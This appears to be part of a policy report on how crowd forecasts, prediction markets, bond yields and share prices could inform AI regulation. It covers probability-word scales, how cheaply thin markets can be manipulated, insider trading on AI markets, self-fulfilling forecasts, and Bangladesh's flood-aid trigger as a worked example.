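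Missing explanations may matter more than the two mentions suggest. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most answers were about method, and others were about who had taken part or the evidence behind the number. One official said that readers struggled with probabilities given without reasons. The RAND platform collected reasons in almost 184,000 written comments, but someone still has to condense hundreds of comments into a paragraph that a minister can use.

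Crowd forecasts suit a threshold review, which has a fixed calendar, better than a release decision, because they take time. Most questions on the intelligence market stayed open for between several months and a year, while the Swift Centre's organiser describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. A public crowd also has little evidence about a model before its release, because only the developer and a few testers have used it.

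Fifteen of the 25 interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. Many thought a senior advocate would achieve more, and one suggested placing forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because every office wants its work to appear there. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) is less confrontational, presenting forecasting as an addition to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

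### Standard words for probability

Even an analyst who welcomes a crowd forecast usually has to translate its probability into words. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets seven levels of likelihood, each with approved terms and a numerical range. The UK equivalent is the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
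|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The standards for probability words exist because readers otherwise interpret the same word very differently. They help only if readers know the scale, and the US and UK scales differ. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, which sounds much more serious.

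Analysts also have to keep likelihood separate from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, for example. The US directive bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The distinction is useful for pooled forecasts, because a forecast of 81% would get the same likelihood term whether it came from five people or five hundred, but could merit different levels of confidence.

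Replacing a probability with a word loses information. The crowd's 81% forecast for a US model above 10^27 FLOP would be "very likely" in a US report. A 79% forecast would be "likely", the same term as for 56%. On the UK scale, 79% falls into a gap between two terms.

The loss also makes it harder to hold analysts accountable. If an analyst writes "likely" and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.30 if the word meant 55% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Mandel suggests scoring such forecasts at the midpoint of the word's range, which would at least treat all analysts alike.

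The scales are almost useless for the rarest dangers. The biosecurity panel's two epidemic forecasts, 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% with more capable AI, would both count as a "remote chance" in a British assessment, so a minister who read both versions could not tell that the risk had risen fivefold.

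## Prediction markets and other prices as signals about AI

Markets differ from polls and panels in that people back their beliefs with money. Prediction markets have grown quickly. *Gambling on the Wild West vibes* (Carr, 2026) reported that trading on Kalshi, a US exchange, rose from an annual rate of $5.5 billion in April 2025 to $178 billion a year later. Betting on sport makes up 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on its rival Polymarket, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. AI markets are a small part of the rest.

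### Markets on AI companies and their models

One of the larger AI markets is on Kalshi, where traders bet on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. They had traded $8.72 million by mid-August, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). In April, Kalshi as a whole traded that much in under half an hour, on average. The market's prices implied a 66% chance for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9% for xAI's Grok.

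Two months later, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of October, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). The two markets have different end dates, so both could be right. But Google hadn't been among the three leaders in August, so a regulator who relied on such prices would have to check them often.

Kalshi settles its market with the LM Arena ranking. Visitors to the LM Arena site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry uses the votes to give each model a strength score, and a model with twice another's score should win two-thirds of their contests. Because the ranking measures which answers people like, a company could climb it by making its chatbot more pleasant to read. A model that only selected partners can use, as Mythos was at first, may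 never appear in the ranking. The market price is therefore weak evidence of which company will have the most dangerous model.

Other AI markets have much less trading. By early November 2026, traders had exchanged a total of $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. Traders could bet on seven ranges, two of which had attracted only about $12,000 each.

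The displayed probabilities look more precise than they are. Polymarket showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A "yes" contract cost 11.1 cents and a "no" contract cost 96.8 cents, which is equivalent to selling "yes" for 3.2 cents. The 7% was the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1. Neither someone who believed the chance was 4% nor someone who believed it was 10% could expect to profit by trading, so the prices were consistent with both estimates.

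### Events many years away

Prices are even less informative about distant events because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, traders can't use their money for anything else until the market settles. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain AI disaster happens within ten years, and a well-informed trader puts the chance at 2%. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. To this trader, a "yes" contract is worth just over 1 cent and a "no" contract about 66 cents. If "yes" trades anywhere between 1 and 34 cents, the trader would do better to buy bonds, so nobody with this view would correct a price of 30 cents.

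For an event due within a month, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to 2.3%. Exchanges can narrow the range for long-term markets by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. No exchange can solve the problem for markets on human extinction, because traders who bet on it correctly could not collect their winnings.

### Interest rates

Government bonds let investors act on beliefs about the next 30 years in a market far too large for one trader to control. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

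A standard version of the theory gives the real interest rate as r = ρ + γg + δ. Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, a three-percentage-point rise in expected growth raises the rate by six points. A yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it by one point. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes extinction. Even a modest chance of either should therefore noticeably affect the price of long-term bonds.

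To test the link with growth, they used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. They found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, but acknowledge that this comparison shows only a correlation and that its data points overlap. None of the countries has sustained growth near 30% a year over the decade or more that long-term bonds cover, so applying the results to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

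In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They wrote that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or markets are badly underestimating it. An official can't determine which is true from the rate alone. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

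Critics doubt that interest rates would have to rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects AI to bring new medicines, for example, might save more to afford them, while someone who expects only cheaper versions of today's goods might save less.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates and another in which AI lowers them. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to build up wealth because the richest will control the most AI labour. They will lend only at high rates, so one-year rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. In his later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households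 differ in what they gain from AI, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. An official could therefore read falling rates as evidence against transformative AI under the first model, but as compatible with it under the second.

### How bonds react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. They examined US government bond yields (the yearly returns to investors who buy at today's price) around the dates of 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. For some bonds, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Many of these falls were too large to be explained by chance, based on a comparison with randomly chosen dates.

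The falls in yields were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's date for general AI moved earlier. In the simple theory, yields should rise when investors expect faster progress. Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that AI profits may go to wealthy households that save more of their income, or that AI may improve public finances and make government debt safer. They conclude that investors probably take transformative AI seriously, but that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

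The result also depends on which models the researcher includes. Björkegren (2025) studied 47 releases in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. The combined effect across all releases was close to zero.

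Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's date earlier and those that moved it later, but Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on that difference. Their samples differ, so the two findings may be compatible, but neither is firm enough to guide a decision. The size of the effect is also puzzling. Björkegren calculates that an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates implies that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%.

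### Share prices and the price of computing power

Share prices are harder to interpret because they depend on who will profit from AI as well as on how fast it improves. In January 2025, the US chip company Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of its market value in a day. Observers attributed the fall to R1, a strong new model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 was a sign of progress in AI, but investors took it as bad news for Nvidia.

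Chow and colleagues point out that the value of the whole stock market could rise or fall on expectations about AI. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. A greater risk of extinction would lower share prices, so a regulator could mistake investors' growing fear of AI for declining interest in it.

High prices for AI shares may also reflect demand for insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people who fear losing their income to AI buy AI shares because these should do well if that happens. They would prefer to own shares in every company that will benefit, but founders and early investors hold much of that equity and some of the companies don't exist yet, so these buyers bid up the few shares on sale. A high price could then mean that investors are frightened of losing their income to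 AI, even if they think it fairly unlikely.

The hourly price of renting AI chips has a similar weakness. It can rise because developers want to train more models or because factories can't produce enough chips, and it can fall because a newer chip makes older ones less attractive. An official would need separate figures on supply to draw conclusions about demand. Hourly prices also reflect what developers need now, so the price of a contract for computing power next year would reveal more about their expectations.

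Central banks already use market prices in their economic forecasts, such as when they estimate expected inflation from the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. In AI policy, using market prices is still mainly a proposal. Chow and colleagues call monitoring real rates a promising way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi describe market beliefs as a potentially valuable input to policy. They presented their work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so some central-bank economists know about it. It is unclear whether any public body has used a market price to set a compute threshold or decide whether a model should be released.

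### The cost of moving a price

A government that wanted a market on its own question, such as whether a model will pass a hacking test by June, would probably attract few traders. It could use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. One common design follows the logarithmic scoring rule, in which a parameter b sets how much money it takes to move the price. Buying enough "yes" contracts to raise the price from p to q costs

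b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If b is $1,000, moving the price from 20% to 50% costs 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about $470. The buyer receives about 1,386 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. If the true chance is 20%, the contracts pay out $277 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is about $193. The table gives the cost of other moves from a correct price of 20%.

| New price | Cost of the contracts | Expected loss |
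|---|---|---|
| 10% | $693 | $44 |
| 25% | $65 | $7 |
| 50% | $470 | $193 |
| 80% | $1,386 | $832 |
| 95% | $2,773 | $1,906 |

The 10% row is the most relevant to a company that wants a risk to look smaller. The company buys "no" contracts for b × ln(p/q) and will probably get most of that money back, because the event probably won't happen. Halving the apparent risk costs it $44 on average, which would be a trivial price for avoiding extra safeguards if a rule required them at 15%.

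The sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising b, since every figure in the table rises in proportion, but this also raises the most the sponsor can lose. If the market opens at 50%, that maximum is b × ln 2, or $693 when b is $1,000. To make a move from 20% to 50% cost $1 million, the sponsor would have to risk almost $1.5 million on a single question.

Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead, so the cost of moving a price depends on how many offers are waiting near it. On both kinds of market, this cost covers only the initial push. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, so a manipulator who wants the false price to last has to keep paying them.

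### Evidence on manipulation

Many researchers expected market manipulation to fail, mainly because traders who know better can profit from a false price. A manipulator should therefore attract informed traders, and might even leave the market more accurate than before. Some early evidence fitted this view. In a 1998 study, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

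Real attempts at manipulation are hard to learn from because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Politicians have bet on themselves to look more popular, and someone apparently tried to move the odds on the prediction market Intrade during the 2012 US presidential election. In a laboratory, researchers can compare prices with and without manipulation, but each study can run only a handful of markets. The traders are usually students who get abstract clues, for instance about the number of balls in an urn, and have no news to follow or experts to consult.

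Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided these problems by running an experiment on 817 real markets, many of them about AI. They used Manifold, a site whose traders bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. They then compared average prices in the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down.

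| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Each bet cost at most about $2, because the researchers excluded markets that cost more to move. They later repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Moving the price by four points cost $15.72 on average, and prices again only partly recovered within a week.

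The distortion may have lasted because other traders treated the changed price as evidence. Someone who sees a price rise from 40% to 45% may assume that the buyer knew something and raise their own estimate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the price never recovers if traders take their beliefs entirely from it. The experiment supports this explanation, though not conclusively. When Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, giving traders another source of information, prices recovered 47% of the way in a week, compared with 23% in other markets.

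Markets with more traders also recovered faster. In those with at least the median number, 33% of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. But even the busiest quarter of the markets had only 56 traders on average, so the results are a better guide to a thin market on an obscure AI question than to one with millions of dollars behind it. They also apply to small, believable changes. A jump from 20% to 80% would probably have made traders suspicious, but a manipulator who only needs to push the price past a cut-off may not need such a large change.

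Markets on the longest-term AI questions could be both easy to manipulate and attractive to manipulators. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may want to influence beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, and that a wealthy trader could easily distort thinly traded markets on the subject.

### Trading on inside information

Prediction markets on AI also attract people with inside information. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets.

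Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, so anyone can look for suspicious patterns. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events involving OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $309,000. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. Patterns like these suggest inside knowledge but don't prove it, since an outsider can open a new account and guess correctly.

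Leaks may also affect prices before a release. Björkegren notes that a market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move four days before the launch. An insider's trades could have caused this, but rumours about the model had been circulating for months.

Several sets of rules apply to such trades. OpenAI bans employees from using non-public information in outside financial markets and can dismiss those who do. Kalshi has reported suspicious trading to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Tech Times links this to an employee of the YouTuber MrBeast, and says the employee was suspended and fined more than $20,000. The commission can also use its anti-fraud rules against people who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential.

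The exchanges were hurrying to tighten their controls by June 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), but they still have to detect most cases after the event. In October, Kalshi was examining a few small, correct bets on the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). A trader who bets little and has no obvious link to the company would be hard to catch.

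### Why an accurate price can still be unfit for official use

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. If an OpenAI employee knows that a launch is set for Thursday and bets on that date until the price reaches 95%, everybody else gets a better forecast. This argument is stronger for a journalist or an investor who only wants to know what will happen than for a regulator, who has to defend a decision and may need to use the market again soon.

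A regulator can't see why a price has moved. Suppose the price of a contract on a model's release this month jumps from 20% to 50%. The buyer may be an employee who knows the launch date, in which case the true chance is close to 100%, or a manipulator who knows nothing, in which case it is still 20%. A regulator who thinks the two equally likely should estimate about 60%, which is about 40 points off in either case. Requiring traders to give their names would help the regulator tell insiders from manipulators, but it would also drive away most of the insiders.

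Insiders can sometimes change the outcome as well as predict it. An engineer who has bet against a launch in July could report a fault that takes until August to fix. In a market on whether a model will pass a safety test, an employee who has bet on a pass could profit by making the test easier, and the price would then be accurate even though the model was no safer.

Honest traders also lose money to insiders, and some will leave, so fewer people remain to correct a wrong price when no insider is trading. A regulator that relied on insiders' trades would be relying on employees to break their contracts, even though it can often learn the company's plans lawfully, for example from the Model Reports that the AI Office receives.

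Market prices can also make sensitive information public. Landymore (2026) reported in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that bets by insiders were giving away military plans. If the price of a contract that pays out when a company withdraws its AI model suddenly rose, hackers could infer that somebody had found a serious flaw, perhaps before the company had fixed it. A confidential report to the regulator would warn officials without alerting attackers.

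### DARPA's cancelled market

The public may object to a government-run market for betting on disasters, as the US government found in 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had planned the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on political and military developments in the Middle East. Critics called it a betting shop for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it before trading began.

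Some of the criticism was practical. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that a market with few participants could be manipulated into giving "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Others feared that terrorists would place bets to draw attention away from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market wouldn't have allowed bets on where or when an attack would happen, which greatly weakens the second objection. Stiglitz's warning is more convincing, given what Rasooly and Rozzi later found on Manifold.

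The moral objection was that the government would be letting people profit from deaths. Better design can't fully remove this objection, because a market on a disaster has to pay somebody when the disaster happens. An official market on epidemics caused with the help of AI would face the same objection, even if its prices were accurate and nobody could manipulate them. The intelligence agencies' 2010 market, which was classified and used points instead of money, drew far less attention. Members of a panel such as LEAP can forecast epidemics without anyone betting money on them.

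## When a wrong forecast changes the decision, and which safeguards help

A forecast can be badly wrong without doing harm if its readers would have made the same decision with a correct one, but a much smaller error can reverse a decision. The damage depends on who made the forecast and what people do with it, and the seven cases differ on both.

| Case | Who forecasts | How many | Role in the decision | Main weakness | Existing protection |
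|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU pool | AI companies | Perhaps 5 to 15 | None yet; a permitted input to a document companies must file | Companies may gain from late dates | The AI Office can compare dates with companies' stated plans |
| Models above a compute threshold | Researchers | Three teams | Advice to the Commission | Guesswork about competition in the industry | Published methods and ranges |
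| Biological risk | Experts and superforecasters | 46 and 22 | Background reading | Epidemics are too rare to check the forecasts | Comparison of the two groups |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | Employees | 16 to 18 | Main evidence for one release, lesser evidence for two | Small sample with an interest in the launch | One outside review, after the release |
| Official reports | Panel of experts; published AI researchers | 339; 2,778 | Background reading | Results depend on the wording and on who answers | Published questions, some scored forecasts |
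| Government platforms | Intelligence analysts; volunteers | 4,300; 3,433 | Background reading | Officials rarely use the results | Scored records |
| Market prices | Traders | A few dozen in many small markets | None documented | Thin markets are cheap to move | Other traders' profit from correcting a price |

None of the seven is an automatic trigger.

### Errors in the forecast and errors in the decision

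Weather researchers have a simple rule for when a forecast justifies action. Suppose a safeguard costs C, a disaster would cause a loss L, and the safeguard would prevent a share r of that loss. If the probability of the disaster is p, acting costs C + p(1 − r)L on average, and doing nothing costs pL. Acting is cheaper when

p > C/(rL).

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, gives the cut-off as C/L, which is the same rule when the action prevents the whole loss.

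If C is $1 billion, L is $20 billion and r is 0.5, the cut-off is 10%. Changing the forecast from 8% to 12% reverses the decision, but a change five times as large, from 30% to 50%, doesn't. The table shows what different errors would cost on average.

| Correct probability | Forecast | Decision | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | Act (right) | None |
| 8% | 12% | Act (wrong) | $0.2 billion |
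| 12% | 8% | Don't act (wrong) | $0.2 billion |
| 1% | 12% | Act (wrong) | $0.9 billion |
| 30% | 8% | Don't act (wrong) | $2 billion |

A wrong decision adds a cost of rL multiplied by the difference between the correct probability and the cut-off. A small forecast error can reverse the decision only when the correct probability is near the cut-off, where a wrong decision adds the least cost. A needless safeguard wastes at most its $1 billion cost, while failing to act before a disaster that is certain to happen would cost $9 billion more than acting.

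The Brier score doesn't reflect any of this. On average, it penalises the harmless error in the first row 25 times as heavily as the error in the second. *GenCast* therefore also measures how much money a forecast would save users with different cut-offs.

Officials can also get the cut-off wrong. If the safeguard prevents only a quarter of the loss instead of half, the cut-off rises to 20%, and acting on an accurate forecast of 12% would be a mistake. Unusually, the biosecurity panel estimated the effect of safeguards as well as the risk. The cut-off also depends on who bears the loss. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would have a cut-off of 100%, so it could reject a safeguard that the regulator wanted even if both accepted the same forecast.

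The method of combining forecasts matters only if the results fall on different sides of the cut-off for acting. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider a case where one source gives 30% and another 80%. The mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds gives 57%. Multiplying the odds, which is correct if the two sources started from the same estimate and then saw independent evidence, gives 63%. An official with a cut-off of 50% would act on all three results, but one with a cut-off of 60% would act only on the last.

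All these comparisons take the forecast at face value. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) defines this as comparing the forecast with the cut-off without any information about its reliability. If events that a panel gave a 12% chance had happened only 6% of the time, an official should read the panel's next 12% as 6% and not act. Weather services have the records to make such corrections, but officials dealing with AI risks mostly have to guess how much to discount a forecast.

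### Why automatic triggers are the most exposed

If a rule imposed a safeguard whenever the pooled forecast passed 10%, an error that lowered the forecast from 12% to 8% would prevent the safeguard. An official who reads the forecast as background may also have another estimate. Suppose that estimate is 6%, and the official averages the two and applies the same 10% threshold. The average is 7% with a pooled forecast of 8% and 9% with one of 12%, so the official imposes no safeguard in either case. The pooled forecast would have to exceed 14% to change that decision. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of the pooled forecast whether it is right or wrong.

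With a fixed cut-off, companies can also see how far they need to move the forecast. If the forecast is 11%, a company would have to lower it by little more than a point to avoid the safeguard. If it is 30%, the company would have to lower it by 20 points, which would probably take several participants acting together.

A wrong forecast is less likely to change a decision when a company files it with a regulator, because officials can question it before acting. When an error is built into a threshold, its cost grows until the threshold is amended. If the wrong threshold costs $0.2 billion a year, the total reaches $1 billion after five years.

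When forecasts serve as background reading, their effect on the decision is rarely visible. An OECD (2025) meeting summary describes scenarios from its AI expert group as a key input to a strategy meeting on AI governance, but does not report how the delegates used them. Of the seven cases, Anthropic's November 2025 survey came closest to triggering a decision automatically, because it had a pass mark.

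### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can prompt people to prevent an event or to bring it about. If a panel warns of a serious cyberattack, governments may add safeguards that stop it. If AI companies see a pooled forecast that their rivals are close to a powerful model, they may hurry, and the model may arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, which the industry came to treat as a target.

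*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) quotes a forecaster on the opposite effect, the "self-destructive forecast", in which voters stay home after reading that an election is already decided. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a high market probability can either make a front-runner's supporters complacent or reinforce the lead, and that past elections don't clearly show which happened.

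When a forecast automatically triggers a policy, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose the chance of an attack is 16% without safeguards and 8% with them, and a rule imposes safeguards whenever the published forecast exceeds 10%. Any forecast above 10% brings in the safeguards and lowers the chance to 8%, while any forecast of 10% or less leaves it at 16%, so no published forecast can match the actual chance.

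This makes a scored record misleading. The forecasters whose published 16% forecast led the government to halve the risk would, on average, get a slightly worse Brier score than a rival who had said 8%. But if the government had listened to the rival, the risk would have stayed at 16%.

Scoring can reward forecasters for making the world more predictable. Someone who honestly gives a coming AI race a 50% chance expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If announcing 95% would make the race 95% likely, they could expect a score of about 0.05 instead. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that scoring rules that normally encourage honesty can give experts this incentive. Chan also proposes rules that remove it, in a model where the user can audit the experts.

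Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found a partial solution for yes-or-no questions. If a forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast almost equal to one that stays accurate after publication. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of several companies will release a dangerous model first. In their simulations, the remaining error was often more than 5–10%, which is enough to move a forecast across many cut-offs.

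Another approach, used in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. In the example, forecasters would give 16% without safeguards and 8% with them. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government does, and the organisers later score the forecast for the action the government took. But a forecaster who wants the safeguards could claim that the risk without them is 90%. If the government then adopts them, nobody can check the claim.

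A forecast can score well even when acting on it didn't help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses this problem in medical treatment decisions. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly, those patients may do badly for lack of it, and the model will look accurate.

### A working trigger for flood aid in Bangladesh

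Flood forecasts avoid most of this problem because they don't change how high a river rises. In 2020, the UN's emergency fund agreed to release more than $5 million for aid in Bangladesh based on such forecasts, before the water arrived (UN, 2020). *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes the scheme's two triggers, both for the Bahadurabad gauging station on the Jamuna river.

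The readiness trigger is met when GloFAS, an international flood model, gives a more than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the flow over three days will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second, a level expected once in five years. The activation trigger is met when the five-day forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre shows water at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level. A once-in-ten-years flood is about a metre above the danger level, but the designers set the trigger 15 centimetres lower because the centre's forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres.

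The scheme has two stages because forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they reach. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines this trade-off between accuracy and lead time. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society checks the forecasts twice a day and confirms when they reach a trigger. The fund has already approved the money, so nobody has to vote on it.

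The forecast reached the readiness trigger on 4 July 2020, and the fund allocated the money within four hours. The river passed the activation level on 14 July, a day earlier than the national flood centre had predicted. By the time the water became life-threatening, more than 220,000 people had received help. The World Food Programme (WFP) reached affected households 100 days earlier than in its 2019 flood response, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*.

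That success is weak evidence of how often the trigger would fail. Before the scheme began, the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data tested both flood models against records going back to 1987. Hassan compares the GloFAS flow with the recorded water levels over the same period.

| | River reached activation level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness level reached | 2 (1988, 2019) | 3 (1995, 2003, 2004) |
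| Readiness level not reached | 3 (2013, 2016, 2017) | All other years |

Three of the five readiness alerts would have been false alarms, and three of the five floods would have had no readiness alert. After a missed alert, agencies would lose several days of preparation but could still act before the flood, because the five-day forecast can trigger the release of money on its own.

Early help can also pay for itself despite false alarms. If two alerts in five are genuine, it must prevent losses of at least 2.5 times its cost when a flood does come. *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth* (Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer, 2026) cites an estimate by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, that each dollar spent on such action could yield up to $7 in avoided losses and other benefits. That figure is an upper limit, and OCHA promotes these schemes.

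Even this trigger has little data. Two of its five alerts were genuine, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of genuine alerts runs from about 5% to 85%. The UN agencies that receive the money don't produce the forecasts, but companies in an EU pool would be forecasting events that determine their own duties.

### Leaving the decision to an official

Keeping forecasts advisory is the simplest safeguard, because an official can ignore a number that looks wrong. *CERES* (2026) describes a famine-warning system that is advisory partly because its coefficients are the author's initial estimates. Its alerts do not automatically release money or supplies.

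Safeguards against acting on a wrong forecast can delay action. Labeille and Kirby (2026), in *The Price of Preparedness*, recount that forecasters gave increasingly serious warnings for 11 months before the UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011. Most of the international response came only after the declaration. The famine killed nearly 260,000 people, and the UN considers the delay one of the causes. Roberts (2026) makes a similar complaint about this year's El Niño in *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not*, a commentary that gives dates and sums. It reports that by November, after months of warning, donors had provided a fifth of the money needed.

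Automatic triggers cost money too, even when they never go off. In Turkana, Kenya, the International Rescue Committee spent six months and about $112,000 registering 1,300 households and watching for a drought or flood forecast that would trigger cash payments to them. The forecasts never reached the threshold, so the households received nothing. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on how often such disasters happen.

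Governments can set a different probability cut-off for each action. In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) chose triggers for the Uganda Red Cross according to how willing it was to take each action "in vain". The cost-loss rule supports this: in the earlier example, an action that prevented just as much harm for a tenth of the cost would be worth taking at a probability of 1%. An AI regulator could ask for extra tests at a low probability and delay a release only at a much higher one. A mistaken forecast of moderate probability would then lead to some unnecessary tests instead of a wrongly cancelled launch, but people would have to agree on several cut-offs instead of one.

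### Making a forecast harder to distort

A minimum number of participants limits how far any one of them can move the forecast. With 25 forecasters, one person can move the mean by at most four percentage points. With eight, one person who raises their answer by 32 points can move the mean from 8% to 12%. But a minimum doesn't help much if the participants have the same information or interests, as Anthropic's staff did. It could also be impossible to meet in a pool as small as the EU's, where a few companies could stop the forecast by refusing to take part.

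Medians and trimmed means reduce the effect of extreme answers. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. For the five cyberattack forecasts of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the trimmed mean is 11.7%. It stays the same if the highest answer rises to 99% or the lowest falls almost to zero. But if the person who said 10% switches to 99%, the 60% is no longer the highest answer and counts towards the average, which rises to 28.3%. The median rises less, from 10% to 20%.

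Libor was an interest-rate benchmark that large banks set by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs. The organisers trimmed the submissions by discarding the highest and lowest quarters, yet several banks manipulated the rate for years. They mostly did so with small, plausible changes to their estimates. Trimming can't detect such changes in the eight-company example either.

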